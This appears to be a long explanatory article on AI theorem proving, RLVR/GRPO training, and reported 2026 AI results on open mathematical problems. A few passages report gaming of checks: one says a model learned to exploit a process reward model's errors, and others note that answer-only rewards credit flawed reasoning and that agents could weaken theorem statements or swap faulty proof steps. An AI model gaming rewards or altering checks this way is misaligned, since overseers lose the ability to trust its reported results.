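
| Problems | Specialised system | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench (672) | Aleph: 672 | 670 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2026 (6) | AxiomProver: 6 | 6 |
| FATE-X, algebra at doctoral level (100) | Leanstral 1.5: 34 | 90 |
| FormalQualBench, theorems at doctoral level (23) | MerLean: 10 | 14 |
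| Research conjectures with known solutions (100) | AlphaProof: 50; a later DeepMind agent: 66 | 78 |

h1 also reached 672 on PutnamBench after extra attempts at the last two problems, at about $18 per problem. On the research conjectures, it matched AlphaProof's score for less than $0.30 per problem using the cheap model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Part of h1's lead comes from its use of newer models, so comparisons that use the same model are more informative. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems with one attempt at each. Goedel-Architect, which assigns the lemmas of a plan to separate agents, solved 597 with the same model, but it took up to four attempts per problem and cost more. But with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, MerLean solved ten of the doctoral-level theorems and h1 solved nine.

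Moalla and colleagues see this as an example of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for the pattern that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. But their own results suggest that people still had to design a good way for the model to work with Lean. AxProverBase, another simple loop, makes the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of errors. With the same model and a limit of $20 per problem, it solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems, whereas h1 solved 69.

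The model in h1 also searches, in the sense that it tries an approach, reads the errors and revises the approach. One successful proof took 95 hours of work. On five open problems, a single long attempt with Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher success rate and cost less than three shorter attempts by the basic version of AlphaProof Nexus. On a sixth problem, all 16 attempts by h1 failed, while the full version of Nexus found a proof.

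These experiments show that a general model with Lean's feedback often doesn't need a separate tree search. It is unclear which kind of training made this possible, because the models' developers haven't disclosed it. The models may also have seen solutions to older benchmark problems in training, though this is less of a concern for the 2026 Olympiad, which took place after the release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

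### Translating entire proofs

AlphaProof's translator only had to translate statements. By late 2026, AI agents could also translate the proofs in research papers. A published proof gives the agent an argument to follow, but it leaves out steps that a mathematician would find obvious and cites results that Mathlib may not contain.

The largest example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project in 2024 to formalise it in Lean, and mathematicians expected this to take years. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude completed a formal proof in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. Anthropic says a researcher occasionally told Claude which parts to do first.

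Dozens of Claude agents worked on the proof in parallel. In the first attempts, they lost track of each other's work and stopped coordinating effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from researchers at Columbia University. It keeps a graph of theorem statements, with links showing which results depend on others. An agent can pick an unproved statement from the graph, prove it, and share the result with the other agents. Every statement that the final theorem depends on needs its own proof, as do the two goals of an induction.

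The finished proof contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib. The agents wrote about six billion tokens to produce it. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two outside programs also checked it, according to Anthropic's companion document. One confirmed that the proof's final statement matches Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

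Smaller projects no longer need a laboratory's resources. *Autoformalization is now very easy*, by the mathematician Armstrong (2026), reports that formalising research went from possible to easy in six months. Armstrong and collaborators formalised a 145-page paper in about 36 hours, producing 270,000 lines of Lean with AI subscriptions that cost $200 a month. One agent coordinated up to 12 others. A cheap model wrote most of the code and got about 80% right, and stronger models repaired the rest. The agents also locked the main statements early so that none of them could later make a theorem easier to prove by changing its statement.

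Wider tests are less encouraging than these successes. *AIProver* (Ganesh, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 771 theorems and proofs that had no public Lean version. Claude Code translated 41.9% of them into Lean with the right meaning, and extra tools and instructions raised this to 79.8%. These results are compatible with Armstrong's, because Armstrong's projects had an expert in charge, several models checking each other and days of computing.

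The main obstacle is often that Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions and lemmas. In *AutoformBench*, Cabannes (2026) gave leading models 341 tasks from advanced mathematics, and success depended more on whether the model could build this missing background than on the area of mathematics. In a separate test, the *LeanMarathon* program (2026) formalised all seven target theorems from two research papers, while Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

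Each formalised paper could make the next one easier by supplying such background, if other people can reuse the code. Buzzard told Anthropic that AI-written formalisations are now solid enough for others to build on. But he also pointed out that the Fermat project still had work to do, since it had promised contributions to Lean's shared library as well as a proof (quoted by ajs1998, 2026, on the forum Hacker News). In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that formalising everything as quickly as possible could do lasting damage.

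## Training language models on reasoning whose answers can be checked

Lean checks every step of a proof, but many mathematics problems have a final answer that a program can check without following the reasoning. If the answer to a contest problem is 204, the program only has to check that a solution ends with 204. RLVR trains language models with this weaker check. The problems and solutions can be written in ordinary prose, but a model can earn the full reward for a flawed argument that happens to end in the right number.

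### One round of training

DeepSeek trained its R1 models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which many later studies also use. For a single problem, one round has four steps:

1. *Sampling.* The model writes several solutions to the problem, each with its own chain of thought and final answer.
2. *Checking.* A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
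3. *Comparison.* The program calculates each solution's *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group.
4. *Updating.* Training makes the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage more likely, and those of solutions with a negative advantage less likely.

The advantage of solution i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

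Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Other results give different advantages:

| Correct solutions out of 8 | Advantage of a correct one | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to score | 0 |
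| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | None to score |

A rare success therefore has a large effect, while the seventh success on an easy problem has little. To stop one group from changing the model too much, GRPO limits the benefit of each update. For each solution, it maximises

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the solution's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. "Clip" keeps that ratio within the given range. With ε = 0.2, raising a correct solution's probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit. A separate penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model.

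In the first and last rows of the table, the solutions all fail or all succeed, so every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest problems therefore contribute nothing to training. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts has an 85% chance of containing no correct solution. AlphaZero didn't face this difficulty when it learned Go, because a game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random.

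### Searching inside the written reasoning

Like AlphaZero, RLVR trains a system on its own attempts, but usually without building a search tree. AlphaZero's search provided a separate training target for every position. GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so a correct step in a failed solution becomes less likely, and only comparing many solutions can correct this. Self-play in the original AlphaGo likewise made good moves in lost games less likely.

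GRPO also has no value function, which in the older method PPO is a second network trained to predict the final reward from a partly written solution. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) leaves it out because the second network is usually about as large as the model, which adds a lot of computation, and because a partial solution is a poor guide to the result when the model may later retract what it wrote. In a test on mathematics problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO when PPO used its usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefit was therefore that it needed less tuning and less computation.

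Instead, the model tries steps, checks them and backtracks in the text it writes. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 had learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, break up difficult steps and change its approach when one wasn't working. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an example from a partly trained model that was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree equation, then wrote "Wait, wait" and returned to the original equation to check its steps.

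R1 also learned to adjust the length of this search. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. It solved 61.8%, averaging 8,793 tokens per problem, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no such training, solved 24.7%, averaging 711. Giving GPT-4o more attempts didn't close the gap. On the 2024 AIME, the American contest that OpenAI used for its o1 charts, a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking.

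Searching through written reasoning is less reliable than AlphaZero's search through moves. No exact rules determine when a line of reasoning has failed, and the verifier checks only the final answer, so the model has to detect failures itself. R1 sometimes got stuck on a wrong approach. It solved 79.8% of the AIME problems on an average attempt but 90.0% within 64 attempts, so starting over still helped.

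### DeepSeek-R1's results and failed experiments

DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, started from a language model with 671 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. It received no demonstrations of reasoning. At each training step, it wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, and DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the requested format. After 10,400 steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew steadily longer, and both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit after 8,200 steps.

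R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples. It then alternated reinforcement learning with imitation of good answers. R1 solved 75% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, which appeared after its training, so it had not simply memorised the answers. Later models have far surpassed these scores. DeepSeek also described what had not worked.

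In early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, because the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. It raised the score of a model with 32 billion parameters to 47.0%, but a model of the same size trained only to imitate R1's solutions, a technique called *distillation*, reached 72.6%.

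DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaZero's training loop. It asked the model to divide its answers into marked steps, used Monte Carlo tree search with a value network to find solutions, and trained both the model and the value network on the results. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess, so the developers limited the number at each point, but the search could then get stuck on a poor line of reasoning. The value network guided every step but was hard to train, so the two networks didn't keep improving each other. Tree search helped the model answer questions after training when a good value network was already available.

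Using a *process reward model* to reward individual steps failed for related reasons. Steps in ordinary reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and the language model learned to exploit the reward model's errors. AlphaProof also had unlimited possible moves, but it made tree search work. Unlike a step in ordinary reasoning, each tactic in Lean is well defined, and Lean can execute it exactly.

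DeepSeek did not rule these methods out, and others have had more success with step rewards. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, report that a model trained with a different kind of step reward solved many problems that an earlier version of the model had failed in 256 attempts, while a model rewarded only for its final answer rarely solved them.

### Do the trained models have new abilities?

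R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that it learned to solve new problems, or that it became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models up to 1,024 attempts per problem before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. On the AIME, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

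AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check whether the base model was guessing, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the seven AIME problems that it had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For five of them, at least one solution was sound, and a sixth was unclear. The pattern was the same in programming, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing the tests.

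They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. These were about as likely as the more probable of the base model's own solutions, which suggests that training had selected from what the base model already wrote. This test covered only two problems. Distillation, by contrast, improved the results at every number of attempts, so comparing results across numbers of attempts can detect new abilities when training adds them.

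Such comparisons have limits, however. A language model gives nearly every possible text at least a tiny probability, so a "new" ability can only mean one that was too rare to find in practice before training. The comparisons also count attempts rather than tokens, even though a trained model often writes much more per attempt. And they don't measure how hard it is to pick out one correct solution among hundreds.

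Other evidence suggests that training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RLVR raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on one attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. Cheng and colleagues' experiments mostly showed the same pattern, except on a planning task. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), training raised a small model's accuracy on AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Its solutions became more alike, with the number of different openings in 16 answers falling from 15.6 to 3.2. It also wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3. With just a few of its decisions replaced, the base model did better within 256 attempts than the fully trained model.

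Some of the improvement may not involve reasoning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which random or wrong rewards raised one model family's mathematics scores. Such rewards give no useful information about the answers, so the models must have relied on habits they already had. But Setlur and Kumar note that training with these rewards has not worked well on harder tests such as the AIME.

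Researchers have also looked for changes inside the networks, with mixed results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model produced but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end. The two studies measured different things, and whether new features appear does not by itself show which problems a model can solve.

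In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) compressed what models had learned into very small changes to their weights. The compressed versions kept 84–97% of the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuning method. Such small changes can't store the training answers, which allowed Zhu and colleagues to prove that much of the improvement carries over to unseen problems of the same kind. The changes also have little room for new facts, but they could still encode a useful habit such as checking one's work.

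### How combining old skills can solve new problems

Setlur and Kumar accept that RLVR often only makes existing abilities more reliable, but they attribute this to short answers (under about 8,000 tokens), a narrow set of problems, and rewards only for final answers. Under these conditions, the easiest way to earn more reward is to repeat whatever has already worked. With longer answers, a model can also earn more reward by alternating between attempts, checks and corrections, because many models are better at checking a solution than at finding one. The base model has each of these skills but rarely combines them in a long chain.

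This could help for the same reason that checking lemmas one at a time helps a prover. A model that gets each of eight steps right 20% of the time solves the whole problem about once in 390,000 attempts, but if it can recognise and redo wrong steps, it needs about 40 attempts at single steps. The model would then have learned no new steps from training, but it could solve a problem that was previously out of reach. The calculation assumes perfect checking, which no model achieves in ordinary prose.

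Setlur and Kumar also argue that a model that has learned this procedure can solve harder problems by continuing for longer than it did in training. On their account, RLVR teaches a model to make good use of test-time compute. A comparison that holds both models to the same low limit on answer length could fail to show this.

### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their result. In an early reply, summarised in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues argued that prolonged training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model even when both get many attempts.

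*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the largest public experiment, found some of both effects when it applied RLVR to a base model with a trillion parameters. The paper describes an initial "discovery" phase, in which training expanded what the model could solve, and a longer "sharpening" phase, in which the model refined its reasoning within those limits. The result suggests that studies of small models may underestimate what RLVR can add, but it comes from a single family of models.

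*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is practically certain to solve it within 256. More training on that problem can't improve this result, but it can make the model's solutions more alike and cause it to lose rare solutions to other problems. In the paper's main experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%.

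When they followed individual problems, they found that training did make some newly solvable, but that the model lost the ability to solve a larger number. They then gave most of the weight in training to problems on which all eight attempts had failed. GRPO would learn nothing from these, so they used a reward of −1 for a wrong answer and did not subtract the group's mean. This makes the failed solutions less likely and leaves more probability for others. The table gives the share of problems solved:

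| Problems and model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base model | 64.5% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500, emphasis on unsolved problems | 75.6% | 91.6% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025, base model | 7.4% | 26.4% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8% | 26.3% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025, emphasis on unsolved problems | 9.9% | 32.0% | 63.3% |

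The experiment shows that RLVR does not have to cause a decline with many attempts, but it is weaker evidence that the model gained new abilities. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain from 53.3% to 63.3% amounts to three problems. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, so some "unsolvable" problems may have gone unsolved by chance. Chen and colleagues tested only models of about 7 billion parameters.

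Cai and colleagues obtained a similar gain in another way. Across five models, ordinary RLVR lowered the average result within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points. They then added three rounds of training, each starting with about 20 solutions by a stronger model to problems at the edge of what the learner could solve. This raised the result to 9.8 points above that of the base models. Reinforcement learning can evidently build on a few new ideas, but here they came from the stronger model.

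Agents that use tools may benefit more from reinforcement learning. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent trained this way did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. However, the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed far more than sixteen attempts to catch up, so this comparison can't show whether KARL's base model would also catch up with more attempts.

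### A model with fully known training data

Nobody can be sure whether an ordinary language model lacked a strategy before reinforcement learning, because the strategy may have appeared in its original training text. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language. The model first learned to apply single rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right symbol within 256 tokens.

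On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model had to combine steps. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it can replace "bae" directly with "a". The original training data contained no such combined steps. The starting model solved only one of the 48 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts, including types harder than any in its training.

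The combined steps became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook the single rules at around 12,500, so a short experiment would have missed them. Training only on successful solutions improved the model faster at first, but the improvement then levelled off. The model copied everything in a successful solution, including invalid steps. GRPO made invalid steps less likely because they were more common in failed solutions.

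This is the clearest evidence so far that RLVR can create strategies that a model did not have, but the new strategies were combinations of rules it already knew. The limit on length also made the problems artificially hard. Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect in an ordinary language model with 4 billion parameters that learned to simplify logic circuits. After training, it could find short solutions in 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before, but they could not check all the text the model had been trained on.

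Learning something that isn't a combination of existing skills is harder. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that methods of this kind can make no progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. Rewarding partial progress as well can get around this. In the experiments in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, models trained this way learned behaviour they had almost never shown before, provided the reward was accurate. Doing the same for reasoning in ordinary prose would require a reliable judge of unfinished work, which DeepSeek had tried and failed to build.

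## From olympiad problems to open problems in mathematics

RLVR is simplest when the answer to a problem is a single number. The International Mathematical Olympiad requires proofs, and in 2024 AlphaProof could write them only in Lean and took up to three days on a problem. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of that year's six problems within the contestants' time limit. Both models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English. Each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. Both failed the same problem, which was in combinatorics, AlphaProof's weakest subject, but nearly all the contestants failed to solve it too.

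According to Live Science, the olympiad's graders marked the work of Google's Gemini Deep Think, which finished well within the time limit. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs. Gemini Deep Think developed several solutions in parallel and combined ideas from them. OpenAI's researchers said their model could reason for hours.

Both companies published the proofs, so anyone can check them, but outsiders can't check the companies' claims about training. Google said it had trained its model by reinforcement learning on proofs and other long problems, and had given it a collection of good solutions and general advice on olympiad problems. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more test-time compute, and said it had used no method made specially for the olympiad. Its researchers said they had used the same approach for an agent and an entry in a programming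 contest. They also said they had gone beyond rewards that a program can check exactly, but they did not explain what graded the proofs during training.

Olympiad problems have known solutions, and a good student can solve one in an afternoon. The research-level questions in the First Proof test are closer to what mathematicians work on. In the test's second round, in June 2026, the best model answered six or seven of the ten questions correctly (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). Within six months, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

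### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a *singularity*, a breakdown in which the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a singularity can form. In its example, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex then spirals inwards and grows longer and thinner, while its energy stays finite.

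OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how, on 1 September, the company set a new internal model to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they worked in groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth and others tried to disprove it, much as AlphaProof divides its attempts between proofs and disproofs.

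The agents also tried easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out a flow. Nearly 100 agents settled it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and included the Euler solution in their prompts. Later it used its coding agent, Codex, to collect and share the most useful ideas from each group. The group that found the proof had received shared ideas and had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

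In AlphaZero, a formula decides which branch gets the next simulation. Here, OpenAI's staff made the largest such decision when they saw the Euler result and moved agents to Navier–Stokes. The Euler problem helped in the way AlphaProof's easier variants do, but AlphaProof updates its weights on the variants, whereas these agents read the solution in their prompts. During the search, OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. It did not say what the extra training contained, or whether 1,000 agents would have been enough, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the result came from using 10,000 agents and how much from the better model.

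The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. All the problems together took about 300 billion. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

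OpenAI published a written proof along with the Lean version, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two do not correspond. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises their paper. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written proof is sound, because an AI system that translates a proof into Lean may replace a faulty step with one that works.

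### 372 results from much shorter runs

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. For most of the results, it gave a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of reasoning in ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate this at 1 million to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000.

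By that estimate, the Navier–Stokes proof took between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as a typical October result. But 10,000 agents shared those 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each, which is about as much as an agent working alone wrote in October. The September search differed in how many agents it used and how they exchanged ideas.

Leech and colleagues also give figures for how many attempts succeeded and how OpenAI's results break down:

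| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a result | 372 | 9% of about 4,000 tried |
| Fully solved | About 234 | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved only in special cases | About 100 | 27% |
| Complete proof in Lean | About 156 | 42% |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% |

Counting only full solutions, the success rate was about 6%. The three-hour average covers only the attempts that produced results. If every failed attempt had taken just as long, OpenAI would have used about 32 hours of computation per result, which is still very little for an open problem. OpenAI hasn't said what would happen if it gave the other 3,600 or so problems the same treatment as Navier–Stokes.

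Other success rates are hard to compare with this one because a laboratory can greatly raise or lower its rate through its choice of problems. Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get an earlier set of ten solutions, which would be 2%. The October results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics, so that set was not made up of easy problems.

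Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard this as normal for research mathematics. An error in one paper could affect others, because some of the papers rely on each other. For example, one paper proves that no algorithm can determine, for any given equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two other results from the release.

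Lean can catch such errors, but only where a formal proof exists. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share of results with formal proofs at about a third, somewhat below the figure in the table. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Kevin Buzzard noted that many of the results had not gone through the strictest tests for proofs in Lean. This backlog may not last long, because Anthropic reported in November that it could do in 30 hours the Fermat formalisation that had taken 11 days in the summer.

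### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good estimate of how many there are below any number x. The error in that estimate depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros that matter lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. If he was right, the error is never much larger than x^(1/2).

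OpenAI's October release included a partial result, a 199-page paper proving that no zero has a real part above 7/8. That limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). Ignoring smaller factors, the limit for x = 10¹⁶ is 10¹⁴, compared with 10⁸ under the full hypothesis. Mathematicians had never ruled out zeros in a strip of fixed width. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI said it had not used its standard procedure for this result, so the three-hour average probably doesn't indicate how long this result took.

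On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis and of a generalisation after months of work with internal Claude models. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This collaboration was much closer than any OpenAI described, and it is unclear how far Claude would have got with a less expert partner.

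The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge did not publish a written version, explaining that the drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. Eight days earlier, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about an AI-generated proof of this kind. They cover the meaning of the theorem as written in Lean, errors when the file runs, hidden assumptions or altered definitions, and faults in Lean's kernel that a false proof could use. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced their answers on 21 November. Two tools confirmed that the theorem was the same as Mathlib's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and the kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

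Mathematicians therefore know the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how well people could follow them and put this one last.

| | Navier–Stokes | October release | Riemann hypothesis |
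|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the problem | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Mostly one agent and one prompt, with about three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute on average | Months of work with Claude |
| People's part in the search | Moved agents between problems and had ideas shared between groups | Posed about 4,000 problems | An expert guided it throughout |
| Proof in Lean | Yes, after 17 more hours | For 42% of the problems | Yes, about 17 million lines |
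| Proof that people can read | Yes, but Lean checked a different argument | Yes | No |

### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

A single counterexample disproves a conjecture about all numbers. For example, the conjecture that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n holds from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone can check this in seconds, so counterexamples suit a system that makes many guesses and tests each one. If AI's successes in mathematics were mostly counterexamples, they would be weaker evidence that it can construct long arguments.

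Counterexamples made up 21% of OpenAI's October results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) covers the whole field and ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples were a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people produced over the previous decade. People and AI systems resolved 95 of these 300 problems in 2026. AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 88 of the 95, according to a passage quoted in Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

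Out of 88 problems, the difference between a fifth and a quarter is only four or five. The figures are good evidence that AI doesn't mainly find counterexamples, but not that it avoids them. Some counterexamples are also hard to check. The Navier–Stokes result is a counterexample to the claim that flows always stay smooth, and the hard part was proving that the flow breaks down.

### What is known about the training

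OpenAI said that it had been training the Navier–Stokes model since 28 August and was still training it. The October results came from the same internal model. For those results, the company published the number of problems tried and an estimate of the compute, but it gave prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of them. It did not say what problems the model had trained on, what the rewards were or how much compute the training took.

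This became a practical question in a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge for almost a year on related problems, using Claude and Codex, and they had a breakthrough in August. OpenAI started its own search after hearing rumours, which it later connected to their work, that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. In a statement that Willison quotes, Buckmaster says he got no answer.

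OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It says anonymised data from their sessions is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that the model had solved the Euler problem independently and by totally different means. But Scientific American reported that the model's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the one Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using. Two groups can reach the same idea separately, so the similarity is not evidence of copying. Without the training data, though, outsiders can't tell whether the search found the method unaided.

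Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argues in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that nobody can judge how well the October system would work outside mathematics, because OpenAI has kept secret how it built and trained the system. He says it might be a real step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers can be checked, "with no generality whatsoever". His objection about training is still valid, but his complaint that the failure rate was unknown was partly wrong, since OpenAI had disclosed how many problems it tried.

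OpenAI's best reply is its 2025 statement that general-purpose reinforcement learning, not a method made for mathematics, had produced the olympiad result. It also said that the Navier–Stokes model's performance was unprecedented on the company's benchmarks, which covered more than mathematics. Some outside evidence fits OpenAI's account. Nature reports that many of AI's advances in mathematics have come from systems based on general-purpose language models, and most of the October results needed no elaborate workflow designed for proofs.

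A general-purpose model can still have had a great deal of specialised training. Suppose half of a model's reinforcement learning consisted of writing proofs checked by Lean. Its developer could fairly call it general because it could also write software and answer questions about history. But its success in mathematics would be weak evidence of how well it would do in a field that made up 1% of its training.

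Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, disagrees with Marcus. In remarks that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. His claim is that the method transfers, which could be true even if the trained model is no better in fields without a test. The Riemann proof can't confirm this claim, because it is another success in mathematics, the field with the best verifier.

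## What happens when the verifier is imperfect

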